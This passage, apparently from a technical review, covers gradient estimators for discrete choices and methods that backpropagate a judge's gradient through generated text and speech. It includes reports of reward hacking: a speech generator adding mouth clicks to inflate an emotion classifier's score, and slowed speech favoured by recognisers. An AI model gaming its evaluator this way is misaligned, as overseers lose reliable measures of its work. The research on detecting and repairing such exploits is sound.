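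On the 128-bit problem, ReinMax came close to the optimum and converged fastest. Liu and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few discrete codes and reconstruct it. They scored each model by a bound on how improbable the training images are under the model, in nats (units of natural-log probability), where lower is better. Over six code sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average score was 116.7 for straight-through, 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 103.2 for ReinMax. On ListOps, a task of evaluating nested arithmetic expressions, test accuracy was 66.3%, 67.3% and 68.1%, in the same order, but the standard deviations were as large as 2.5 points, so these differences are weak evidence.

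In the same experiments, ReinMax beat RODEO, a version of REINFORCE with stronger variance reduction, on all three image datasets, scoring 97.8 to RODEO's 100.5 on MNIST, where lower is better. The score-function estimators, REINFORCE and RODEO, did better than ReinMax on versions of the bit problem with large batches or few variables, because using enough samples averages out their noise but not ReinMax's bias.

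### Less noise from the same draw

In straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the judge's slope depends only on the winning token, but the softmax derivative also varies with the Gumbel noise, and many different sets of noise produce the same winner. Paulus and colleagues reduce this variation by Rao-Blackwellisation, which here means replacing the softmax derivative with its average given the winning token. Their estimator, Gumbel-Rao, draws the token, then uses a closed formula to draw K sets of noise that would have made it win, and averages the derivative over them. The judge still runs only once.

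Gumbel-Rao's mean squared error is provably never higher than that of straight-through Gumbel-softmax. It lowers the variance without changing the average estimate, so the bias remains. In practice, this lets developers lower the temperature. On ListOps expressions of up to ten symbols, straight-through Gumbel-softmax scored 65.8% at τ = 1, but 59.3% at τ = 0.1 and 38.8% at τ = 0.01. With ten sets of noise, Gumbel-Rao stayed between 66.4% and 66.9% at all three temperatures. Using 1,000 sets added little.

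Larger batches also reduce this variation, so Gumbel-Rao helps most when batches are small. For autoencoders with 16-way codes, it improved the test bound from 98.8 to 96.8 at a batch size of 20, but only from 92.6 to 92.2 at 200. REINFORCE with a running-average baseline did much worse in the same tests, at 169.4 and 129.5, which shows why many people accept a biased estimator.

ReinMax is also noisy. In an autoencoder that Wang and Bui trained, its gradient estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. They trace the noise to the term ST[(π + D)/2], where the softmax derivative depends on the random draw D. Replacing D in that term with the policy's most likely token lowered the standard deviation to 2.9 but made the bias too large for training to work.

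The two new estimators, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, both reduced the variance but increased the bias somewhat. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps the term but subtracts a control variate, a straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate that tends to err in the same direction, and adds back an approximation of that estimate's average. One or the other had the best training bound in five of six autoencoder configurations, but the largest improvement on ReinMax was 0.85 nats, from 101.09 to 100.24. Sampling the extra noise makes such estimators about three times slower.

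### A route through diffusion

Gourevitch and colleagues replace the Gumbel construction with a diffusion process, which turns random noise into a sample by removing the noise in stages. Diffusion models normally have to learn to denoise, but for a choice among tokens with known probabilities, the best guess of the clean one-hot vector has an exact formula. It is the softmax of the sum of the logits and a multiple of the current noisy vector. Every stage is smooth in θ, so backpropagation can pass through all of them.

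With a single stage, ReDGE reduces to the straight-through estimator. With more stages, the second-to-last noise level, t₁, acts like a temperature. As t₁ approaches zero, the outputs become nearly one-hot and the gradient vanishes for almost every noise draw. The recommended settings are three to five stages and a t₁ between 0.5 and 0.9, where t₁ = 1 corresponds to straight-through.

One test used Sudoku, with a score that penalises rows, columns and blocks with missing or repeated digits. A weak generative model solved about 1% of 1,000 puzzles. Adjusting its token probabilities using ReDGE's gradients raised this to 89%, while the strongest older estimators levelled off in the mid-80s and straight-through did much worse. Optimising the digit probabilities directly, without the generative model, changed the ranking. The best estimators then solved over 90%, and ReDGE and Gumbel-softmax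 solved fewer.

The other test is closer to training against a neural judge. An image generator chose 576 codes, each from 16,384 possibilities, and CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a caption, scored the image. ReDGE and plain straight-through performed about equally well, and ReinMax did far worse. One plausible reason for the reversal is that the Sudoku penalty is quadratic in the digits, a case ReinMax handles without bias. CLIP is a deep network, so its slopes at two codes may be a poor guide to how the score changes between them. ReinMax's extra variance could also explain the reversal.

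### What the benchmarks leave open for text

In the autoencoder and ListOps experiments, the network that receives the discrete choice trains together with the part that makes it, so the receiving network can adapt so that its gradients become useful. A judge is normally frozen and cannot adapt in this way.

Most of these tests also draw their variables independently, given the input. In text, each token changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so an error in one derivative can carry over into others. ListOps involves a sequence of dependent choices, but the expressions in these experiments have at most 100 symbols. The image test approaches the scale of a paragraph, but it adjusts each image's codes separately and doesn't train a policy that has to work on new inputs. Nel's GRADE does train a language model with one of these estimators.

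Finally, the measure of success in each case is the quantity being optimised or something very close to it. For example, a higher CLIP score counts as a better image. This is fair for comparing optimisers, but it can't detect exploitation.

### Checking an estimator before using it

No estimator came out best on all these tests, so it makes sense to check an estimator's gradient on the judge being used. The most exact check is to enumerate every output of a small case. Liu and colleagues used an autoencoder with four codes of eight values each, which has 4,096 possible outputs, and computed the true gradient by summing J(y) · ∇π(y) over all of them. For text, one could fix most of a reply and leave three positions open with ten candidate tokens each. The judge's scores for the 1,000 resulting texts are all that is needed from it to compute the true gradient.

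The natural measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Wang and Bui average 1,024 estimates before comparing them with the exact gradient, because a low cosine could otherwise mean either bias or noise. They report the variance separately. They also repeat the comparison every five epochs, which is necessary because an estimator's accuracy can change during training. In the one-bit example, straight-through agrees with the exact gradient at p = 0.5 but has the wrong sign at p = 0.2.

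At full scale, enumeration is impossible, but a score-function estimate from many samples can serve as the reference because it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected judge score. Noise in the reference lowers the cosine even for a perfect estimator. The size of this effect can be estimated by splitting the samples in half and computing the cosine between the two halves' gradient estimates. If that cosine is about 0.33, the noise in the full reference is as large as the gradient itself, and a perfect estimator would have a cosine of only about 0.71 with the reference.

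Testing a single direction takes far fewer samples. For a proposed update v, the average of J(y) · (v · ∇log π(y)) estimates how fast the judge's score would rise along v. A negative value means the update would lower the score. In the one-bit example at p = 0.2, about 200 draws without a baseline put the slope two standard errors from zero, enough to reveal the wrong sign.

As a last check, the developers sample texts from the policy before and after an update and score both sets with the real judge, with its actual cut-off rather than a smoothed one. For example, straight-through might move p from 0.2 to 0.15. Its slope of −0.5 predicts a gain of 0.025, but the expected score falls by 0.005. Small changes are hard to detect with a yes/no judge. Distinguishing a pass rate of 22% from one of 20% at two standard errors takes about 3,300 texts from each policy, so it is better to compare after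 several updates than after one.

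## Sending a classifier's gradient through generated text and speech

Nel's method, GRADE, applies straight-through Gumbel-softmax to a language model. It backpropagates from a classifier's score through the generated tokens into the model. Researchers at Alibaba train speech generators in much the same way. They found that one generator learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised an emotion classifier's score but made the speech worse.

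### How GRADE works

In the version Nel recommends, the training program goes through three steps for each token:

1. The policy computes its logits, and the program keeps the 256 highest.
2. The program adds Gumbel noise to them, passes the winning token forward as a one-hot vector and keeps the soft token's derivative for the backward pass.
3. The program multiplies the one-hot vector by the policy's embedding table and feeds the result back to the policy, which then computes the next token.

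Once the text is complete, the program multiplies the same one-hot vectors by the judge's embedding table and runs the judge. The loss to be minimised is

loss = −reward + α · KL

where KL is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gradient reaches each token by two routes. One leads directly from the judge, and the other leads through the later tokens, since each token affects what the policy writes next.

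Suppose the policy has written "The film was" and draws "fine". The slope of the judge's score might be high for "superb" and low for "dreadful". The update makes "superb" more likely and "dreadful" less likely, although the policy drew neither. REINFORCE would have to sample both words, probably many times, to get the same information.

### What the judge has to provide

GRADE needs the judge's derivatives, so it can't use rule-based answer checkers or judges behind an API. Nel acknowledges in the paper's limitations that GRADE can't use arbitrary external rewards, but claims in the introduction that it can optimise arbitrary reward functions. Nel also criticises methods such as DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because they can't use rule-based systems as rewards, although GRADE can't use them either.

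The judge and the policy must also share a vocabulary. A one-hot vector records only a position in the policy's list of tokens, so if position 500 is "cat" for the policy and "tax" for the judge, the judge receives the wrong text. Ordinary training avoids this problem by converting the policy's tokens to text and then splitting the text into the judge's tokens, but this conversion has no derivative, so a gradient can't pass through it. Nel built the judge from the same base model as the policy. An open-weight language model from the policy's family could also be the judge, with its probability of answering YES as the score.

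The third requirement is memory. REINFORCE can generate a text without recording anything for backpropagation, then compute the log-probabilities of all its tokens in one pass. GRADE has to backpropagate through the generation, one token after another. Nel saves memory by storing only the top 256 entries of each soft token and recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass. Even so, 250 training steps took about two hours, compared with one hour for REINFORCE, and the texts had at most 64 new tokens.

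### The film-review experiment

Nel trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. The judge was a sentiment classifier that Nel trained on 5,000 reviews. It classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. Nel then trained each policy for 250 steps on 16 prompts at a time, with α = 0.1.

The comparison included PPO and REINFORCE with a running-average baseline. PPO is a policy-gradient method that clips its updates, as GRPO does, and trains a second network to predict the expected score.

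| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Reported gradient spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 |
| GRADE, soft tokens only | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | not given |

With 25,000 test prompts, the average rewards are precise to about 0.005, but only for these particular policies. Nel describes no repeated runs, so luck in training could account for part of the differences. The significance tests can't rule this out, because they compare rewards from the last 50 or so steps of the same runs.

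The results also lack the starting model's score. REINFORCE's KL stayed near zero, so its policy had hardly changed, and much of its 0.617 score may have come from the starting model. With the same learning rate for all methods, straight-through GRADE raised this classifier's score faster per step, but the experiment doesn't show how a well-tuned REINFORCE, or GRPO with several answers per prompt, would have done in the same two hours.

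### New prompts, same judge

Straight-through GRADE's test reward exceeded its best validation reward. Nel takes this as a sign that the method generalises well, but timing is a simpler explanation. Nel ran validation every 100 steps, so the last one probably came at step 200, while the test came after step 250, and the reward had been rising throughout.

A larger problem is that the same classifier scored the training, validation and test texts. Testing on new prompts therefore shows only whether the policy has memorised its training prompts, not whether its reviews are good. If the classifier gives a high score to any review containing "a wonderful, moving masterpiece", a policy that always adds this phrase will do just as well on new prompts. Nel describes the task as controlling sentiment while keeping the text fluent, but reports neither a measure of fluency nor results from a reference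 judge, an evaluator that plays no part in the reward. The classifier's 90% accuracy is little reassurance, because Nel measured it on reviews written by people.

The policy's KL from the starting model reached about 10 to 12. KL is an average log ratio, so at a KL of 10 the trained policy is about 22,000 times more likely than the starting model to write one of its own typical texts. A far smaller change can raise a score by this much. If a yes/no judge accepts half of the starting model's texts, a policy can get 76% accepted at a KL of only 0.14, by making accepted texts more likely and changing nothing else. The rest of the change in Nel's policy may have been harmless, such as a narrower choice of words, or it may have made the reviews worse. The experiment doesn't show which, so it can't rule out exploitation.

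The reported KL is also hard to reconcile with the loss. At α = 0.1, a KL of 10 to 12 adds a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2, more than the maximum reward if the reward is a probability. The starting model would then have had a lower loss than the trained policy. Possibly the loss averages the KL over tokens while the plot shows the sum, which would make the penalty up to 64 times weaker than it looks. Anyone who reuses Nel's value of α should check this in the code first.

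### A variance claim that the measurements contradict

Nel credits straight-through GRADE's success to its low gradient variance and offers a general proposition in support. Under mild conditions on the reward, the Gumbel-softmax gradient supposedly never has a higher variance than REINFORCE's. The version of GRADE without straight-through uses exactly this gradient, and its reported spread is 68.44, about 1,400 times REINFORCE's. (The results table calls these figures variances and the text calls them standard deviations, but the contradiction is the same either way.)

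The one-bit example also contradicts the proposition. Its score is a smooth quadratic, yet the Gumbel-softmax estimate at τ = 0.1 had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 0.505 for REINFORCE without a baseline. The proof sketch assumes that pathwise gradients vary less whenever the reward is smooth, which is often but not always true. It is less likely to hold for long texts, because the gradient passes through the policy once per token and the product of that many derivatives can become very large; Nel saw gradient norms above 200.

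Straight-through GRADE's spread of 0.003 doesn't prove much either, because multiplying any gradient estimate by 0.1 cuts its standard deviation tenfold without adding information. Judging the estimate requires both its bias and its spread relative to the size of the true gradient, and Nel reports neither.

The experiment also provides little evidence about low temperatures, because Nel planned to lower τ from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but stopped after 250, when τ was still about 1.8. In the earlier example with three tokens, the winning token makes up 45% of the soft token at τ = 2. The version without straight-through fed such blends to the policy and the judge. Its training reward stayed around 0.35, although the finished policy scored 0.590 on the test set, so the judge apparently scores blends lower than real text.

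Experiments on reasoning models suggest why blends are a poor guide. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, fed models the whole probability distribution over tokens instead of a single sampled token. The models' next predictions were nearly the same as if they had received only the most likely token. If judges respond to blends in the same way, adding a little of another token will barely change the score, even when replacing the whole token would change it a lot.

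### Gumbel noise without the judge's gradient

Some methods use Gumbel-softmax but never differentiate the judge. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) train models that reason in soft tokens and write only the final answer in ordinary ones. Gumbel noise makes each attempt at a question different. An answer checker scores the attempts, and the model is updated as in GRPO, except that the probability density of the noisy logits replaces the probability of the drawn token. The method can therefore use any judge and allow long reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens in training. Over three models and five maths benchmarks, average accuracy was only 0.13 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct was 2.19 points higher. The method is sensitive to its settings, and training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the Gumbel temperature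 from 0.1 to 0.25.

### Scoring speech before it becomes sound

Many speech generators contain a language model that turns text into speech tokens, each representing a fraction of a second of speech. A second network and a vocoder then turn the tokens into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced DiffRO, which computes the reward from the tokens and so avoids the heavy computation of converting them to sound. Like GRADE, it draws the tokens with Gumbel-softmax and backpropagates from the judge into the language model.

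The judge is a speech recogniser, and the reward is the log-probability it gives to the text the generator was supposed to read. To solve the vocabulary problem, Gao and colleagues replaced the recogniser's audio input with an embedding layer for speech tokens and trained it on more than 13,000 hours of speech. The resulting judge imitates judges that work on audio, but is slightly less accurate. It got 11.3% of the words wrong on English recordings, compared with 8.67% for the original recogniser.

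DiffRO clearly reduced pronunciation errors. The table gives error rates before and after DiffRO, measured by other speech recognisers on the finished audio. The figures for human recordings and for CosyVoice 3, Alibaba's later speech generator, come from *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

| Speech | Chinese | English | Difficult Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.56% → 0.78% | 2.75% → 1.89% | 6.91% → 5.58% |
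| CosyVoice 3, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.16% → 0.75% | 2.02% → 1.76% | 6.08% → 5.09% |
| CosyVoice 3, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.12% → 0.71% | 2.21% → 1.45% | 5.83% → 5.66% |
| Human recordings | 1.26% | 2.14% | not given |

This is better evidence than GRADE's test reward, because the recognisers that measured the errors were not used in the reward and worked on the actual sound. But they now make fewer errors on the synthetic speech than on human recordings, so an even lower error rate may not mean that people would find the speech any better.

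With other rewards, the judge's score diverged from how the audio sounded. To test control, Gao and colleagues trained the generator to produce speech of a chosen quality on a five-point scale. The same judge rated the tokens, and a separate program rated the audio.

| Target quality | Judge's rating of the tokens | Rating of the audio |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.82 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 |
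| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 |

The policy came close to every target according to the judge, but the audio hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the training had worked. Gao and colleagues explain that the later stages, which were trained on clean recordings, remove the noise that the language model puts into its tokens.

The emotion results need similar caution. With an emotion reward, the share of happy-sounding Chinese samples rose from 92% to 100%, and the share of sad-sounding ones from 52% to 76%. But emotion2vec, the classifier that measured these shares, had also labelled the emotions in the judge's training data, so the judge may have learned its errors. The generator also began to add laughter, sobs and breaths. These may be real expression or sounds that such classifiers associate with emotion, and only human listeners could tell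 which.

### Side effects in CosyVoice 3

Du and colleagues acknowledge that DiffRO still has a "hacking" problem. The generator is supposed to copy a given speaker's voice, but after DiffRO the smaller model's English speech resembled that voice slightly less (similarity fell from 0.718 to 0.695). This is a milder fault than raising the judge's score without making the words clearer, because the words did become clearer while a quality the judge doesn't measure got a little worse. Du and colleagues suggest adding voice similarity to the reward but expect that this could bring back some pronunciation errors. They report that adding an emotion reward can also harm pronunciation.

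Another side effect is slow speech, which is easier for recognisers to transcribe. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, counter it with a rule that penalises samples whose length is far from the median of their group. The rule has no derivative, so DiffRO can't use it, and they therefore combine DiffRO with GRPO. GRPO scores complete samples with such rules, and DiffRO adds the recogniser's gradient.

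Simply adding the two losses gave an error rate of 6.24% on English text, worse than the 6.07% before training and the 5.69% with DiffRO alone. This was probably because random sampling sometimes produces speech that repeats itself and never stops, and the recogniser's gradient on such a sample is harmful. Applying DiffRO only to samples with a positive advantage lowered the error rate to 5.40%, and adding the length rule lowered it to 5.28%.

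*SwanVoice* (2026) notes that it could have differentiated through its recogniser, but it used only the recogniser's scores because the gradient would have complicated the training program.

### Clicks that sound like emotion

The clearest report of exploitation with this kind of training comes from the laboratory that developed DiffRO. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DiffRO to make CosyVoice 2 more expressive, with an emotion classifier as the judge. The policy learned to insert mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds like "p" and "t". Wang and colleagues report that these noises raised the judge's score while the speech's naturalness and pronunciation got worse.

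They blame the gradient's directness, which they say amplifies any flaw in the judge and quickly leads the policy to it. But exploitation can also happen without such a gradient. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains speech generators from scores alone, reports that it often occurred when optimising a single reward.

RRPO keeps the policy's training method and improves the judge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the emotion classifier on 10,000 Mandarin recordings that people had labelled with one of five emotions, and used three techniques to make the classifier harder to exploit.

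The first is label smoothing. The training target is 92% confidence in the labelled emotion, rather than 100%, with 2% for each of the other four. The policy's reward is the negative of the classifier's training loss, so in principle it peaks when the classifier is 92% confident, and exaggerating the emotion beyond that point no longer raises the reward.

The second technique cuts a segment out of one recording, adjusts its loudness and lays it over part of another. The target becomes a mixture of the two recordings' emotions, weighted by how long and how loud the added segment is, so a short, faint segment barely changes it. This teaches the classifier not to judge the emotion of a whole sentence by one brief sound, the error that made the clicks effective.

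The third is adversarial training. For each recording, the program finds the small change to the classifier's internal representation that most increases its loss. It then trains the classifier to give the right answer despite that change.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
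|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The listeners preferred RRPO on both measures. It beat DiffRO in naturalness by 0.20 points, more than the uncertainty of about 0.16 that the two intervals imply if the ratings are independent. The evidence that DiffRO made speech less natural is weaker. Its naturalness score was 0.11 points below the fine-tuned system's, with an uncertainty of about 0.15, though Wang and colleagues call it substantially lower. DiffRO's emotional expression was better than the fine-tuned system's, so part of its higher reward probably reflected real improvement. The paper gives neither the judge's scores during training nor a count of the clicks, so we don't know how much DiffRO exploited the judge.

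It is also unclear which part of the repair worked. Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on three public collections of emotional speech, adding one technique at a time.

| Classifier | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Chinese) | ESD (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO's original | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With mixing as well | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
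| With adversarial training as well | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

The original classifier's 66.0% matches the figure Gao and colleagues published for their judge, so the first row apparently shows a classifier that was not trained on the 10,000 labelled recordings. There is no row for plain fine-tuning on those recordings, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the three techniques and how much from better labels. The accuracies were also measured on recordings of people, whereas an exploit depends on how the classifier responds to sounds the policy generates. Training a separate policy against each version of the classifier would have shown directly which technique stops the clicks, but Wang and colleagues did not do this. All the labelled recordings came from one male speaker, so it is also unknown whether the repair works for other voices.

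## Replacing the judge with a differentiable surrogate

GRADE and DiffRO need the judge's derivatives, so developers have to build a surrogate before using such methods with a length filter, an answer checker or a judge behind an API. If the judge follows a simple rule, they can smooth the rule by hand. Otherwise they can train a network to predict the judge's scores.

### Smoothing a known rule

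Suppose a filter accepts texts of at most 100 words. With n for the number of words, a smooth version is

S = sigmoid((100 − n)/T)

The temperature T, measured in words, controls how gradual the cut-off is. The table shows how much the score rises for each word removed from a text of 100, 120 or 200 words. The last column gives the score of a 105-word text, which the real filter scores 0.

| T | Slope at 100 words | Slope at 120 words | Slope at 200 words | Score of a 105-word text |
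|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0035 | practically 0 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.0098 | 0.0003 | 0.44 |

A larger T gives longer texts a usable gradient but approximates the rule less accurately, including for texts below the limit. At T = 20, an 80-word text scores only 0.73, so the policy can raise its reward by shortening texts that already pass.

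Researchers who train image search engines face the same trade-off. They want to maximise average precision, which measures how well an engine ranks relevant images above irrelevant ones. Calculating it involves comparing pairs of similarity scores with a hard step. *Smooth-AP* (2020) replaces the step with a sigmoid, and its measurements confirm that a lower temperature brings the smoothed value closer to the true one. *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021) gives a small example of the drawback of a low temperature. An irrelevant item scored 0.13 and 0.14 higher than two others. Those differences fell on the flat part of the sigmoid, so the item received no gradient, although lowering its score would have improved the ranking.

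*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) treats a comparison as saturated if the two scores are more than four temperatures apart, where the slope is below 7% of its peak. In the length example, that point is 120 words at T = 5. When the researchers trained repeatedly on a single batch at a temperature of 0.0001, a standard smoothed loss gave most relevant images no gradient, and training stalled. At 0.1 there was plenty of gradient, but the approximation was too loose to produce good results. The paper's solution is to compare each relevant pair with about a million others instead of about a thousand, so that some comparisons always fall within range. Developers can't do this with a length filter, which makes only one comparison per text, but they can start with a large T and lower it as the texts get closer to the limit.

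The penalty max(0, n − 100) is an alternative to the sigmoid. It has a slope of 1 for every text over the limit, however long, and a slope of 0 below it. Because every rejected text has a penalty of at least 1, an average penalty of 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of the texts pass. The sigmoid offers no such guarantee. If every text has 101 words, the average score at T = 5 is 0.45, but the filter rejects all of them. *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* makes a similar objection to sigmoids in ranking, where the smoothed value can be above or below the true one.

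But the penalty has its own surrogate error, because it depends on how far a text exceeds the limit, and the filter's decision doesn't. A policy that always writes 101 words never passes, and its average penalty is 1. A policy that writes 100 words 99% of the time and 300 words otherwise passes 99% of the time, but its average penalty is 2, so training on the penalty would favour the first policy.

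### The word count needs a derivative too

Smoothing the cut-off gives the score a slope in n, but n is a count of discrete tokens. To backpropagate further, developers can write the count in terms of the one-hot vectors D for the drawn tokens:

n = Σ aₜ · (w · Dₜ), summed over positions t

Here w is a list with a 1 for every vocabulary item that starts a new word and a 0 for every other item. The factor aₜ is 1 until the policy draws the end-of-text token and 0 afterwards. It is the product of (1 − the end-of-text entry of D) over all earlier positions, so it is differentiable too. With the straight-through estimator, the forward pass counts the words exactly, and the backward pass computes a slope for every possible token at every position.

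The slope for ending the text at a given position is minus the number of words after it, which is exactly how much ending there would change the length. But multiplying this by the sigmoid's slope can make the estimated gain far too small. Ending a 200-word text after 50 words would turn a rejection into an acceptance, a gain of 1. The estimated gain, 150 times the sigmoid's slope at 200 words, is only about 0.00000006 at T = 5 and 0.05 at T = 20. The penalty max(0, n − 100) doesn't have this problem, because its slope is the same at 200 words as at 101.

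Other rules need other smooth parts. Recall@k, for example, is the share of all relevant items that appear among a search engine's top k results. Patel builds a surrogate for it from differentiable versions of sorting and counting, and suggests reusing these parts for new surrogates.

### Training a network on the judge's scores

Nobody can conveniently smooth a set of unit tests or a language model behind an API. But the judge can score any number of outputs, and developers can train a network S on these examples by minimising

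surrogate loss = average of (S(y) − J(y))²

If the judge answers yes or no, this trains S to estimate the probability that the judge accepts y.

The result depends heavily on which outputs the surrogate learns from. Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, tested this on a program that draws boxes around the words in photographs. The judge was the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, which is awkward to differentiate when the boxes are rotated. They compared three surrogates, trained on randomly distorted boxes, on the program's own boxes, and on both. The last column gives the F₁ score, which combines the share of words the program found with the share of its boxes that were right.

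| Surrogate's training data | Surrogate error | F₁ score |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate (before this training) | – | 77.4% |
| Random distortions | High | 74.8% |
| The program's own outputs | About ten times lower | 78.0% |
| Both | About ten times lower | 80.7% |

Random examples covered the whole range of scores but didn't resemble the program's outputs, and the program got worse when it was trained with a surrogate that had learned from them. A surrogate trained on the program's outputs was as accurate as one trained on a mix of both, but its gradient helped much less. Patel and colleagues think it overfitted to those outputs and learned little about how the score changes near them, which the gradient has to describe.

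They saw the same pattern when they trained a program to read words in photographs, with edit distance as the judge. A surrogate trained only on the program's outputs was accurate but did not improve the program. Training the surrogate on mixed data reduced the total edit distance on all seven test collections, by 10% to 40% for a weaker program and by 2% to 21% for a stronger one. This surrogate took the program's probabilities for each character as input, not only the finished text, so its training data included blends of characters. This is useful when combining a surrogate with Gumbel-softmax, because a surrogate trained only on real text may respond arbitrarily to soft tokens.

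### Refitting while the policy changes

Even a well-chosen set of examples goes out of date, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the surrogate has not seen. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, addressed this early on for programs that remove noise from speech recordings. Their judge was PESQ, a standard formula that rates speech quality by comparing a recording with a clean original. They expected the surrogate to be accurate only near the recordings it had learned from, and so they repeated three steps:

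1. The policy cleans some noisy recordings, and the judge scores the results.
2. The surrogate trains on these scores, and on clean recordings with a target of 1.
3. The policy trains on the surrogate's gradient, minimising (S(y) − 1)².

MetricGAN is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also alternate between training a generator and training a second network to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. In MetricGAN, the second network is trained to predict the judge's score instead.

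The average PESQ score on noisy test recordings was 1.63. Ordinary training, which imitates clean recordings, raised it to 2.03, and MetricGAN raised it to 2.13. A method that perturbs the policy's parameters and uses only the scores reached 2.10, but it needed a policy that had already had ordinary training and was sensitive to its settings. Fu and colleagues didn't compare their method with REINFORCE. In a listening test, 15 people compared pairs of recordings and preferred MetricGAN's to those from ordinary training, so the small rise in PESQ reflected an audible improvement.

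*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) refits the surrogate because the policy easily fools a fixed one, raising the surrogate's score while the judge's falls. The paper also found that a surrogate trained only on the newest outputs forgets how the judge scored earlier ones, so the method stores old outputs with their scores and adds a random sample of them at each refit.

| Share of stored outputs reused | PESQ | Predicted rating of background noise |
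|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.82 | 3.38 |
| 10% | 3.02 | 3.23 |
| 20% | 3.05 | 3.15 |

Reusing 30% brought no further gain. The last column shows a formula's prediction of how listeners would rate the background noise, with higher values meaning less intrusive noise. This score fell as PESQ rose, although similar predictions for signal distortion and overall quality improved. Fu and colleagues ran no listening test this time, so it isn't clear whether the recordings sounded better overall.

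### Right values, wrong slopes

The policy never uses the surrogate's values directly. It uses the slopes, and the squared loss doesn't constrain those. Suppose the judge's score is simply x, and the surrogate is

S(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x) when it should always be 1. The slope varies between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at 47% of points. The problem is worse with text because the judge's scores don't determine the slopes at all, as the example of the four one-bit judges with identical verdicts showed.

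Fitting a yes/no judge's outputs too closely is also harmful. A perfect surrogate would jump from 0 to 1 exactly where the judge does and be flat everywhere else, so it would have no useful gradient either.

A common remedy is to control the slopes while training the surrogate. Patel and colleagues add a gradient penalty:

surrogate loss = (S(y) − J(y))² + λ · (‖slope of S in y‖ − 1)²

Here ‖slope‖ is the overall size of the gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty would remove the ripple in the example, because slopes of −9 and 11 are both far from size 1. MetricGAN uses a related constraint that limits how much a small change in the recording can change the surrogate's score. Neither remedy ensures that the gradient points the right way, because a surrogate can have a slope of the right size in a direction that doesn't affect the real judge's score. Patel and colleagues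 acknowledge this, and they evaluate the slopes by whether the trained program does better according to the real judge.

In *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement that the surrogate's values match the judge's. They argue that the surrogate only has to rank outputs in the same order. They train it to maximise Spearman's rank correlation with the judge, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly. Computing ranks isn't differentiable either, so they use a smooth approximation, and they keep the gradient penalty.

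A toy experiment used a network with random weights as the judge and trained two surrogates, one to match the judge's scores and one to match its ranking of inputs. Adjusting inputs along the first surrogate's gradient made the judge's score worse, while following the second surrogate's gradient improved it considerably. The gains on real tasks were more modest. Accuracy on ImageNet image classification rose only from 76.5% to 76.8%. In locating people's joints in photographs, the surrogate's rank correlation with the judge was 0.86, compared with 0.47 for the usual loss.

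Huang and colleagues train their surrogate once and then leave it fixed, which seems to contradict the warning in *MetricGAN+*. But their tasks have a correct answer for every input, and they report that the surrogate works better combined with the ordinary loss, which pulls the predictions towards those answers. A policy that writes open-ended text has no correct answer to be pulled towards, so a fixed surrogate is riskier there. Ranking also helps less with a yes/no judge, because its verdicts don't rank the accepted outputs against each other, or the rejected ones.

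### TDM-R1

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines ranking and refitting to train a diffusion model that can already generate an image in four steps instead of dozens. It uses two judges, neither of which has a usable derivative. The main one is GenEval, an automatic benchmark that checks whether an image shows the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The other, used in a separate run, reads the text in the image and computes its edit distance from the requested text.

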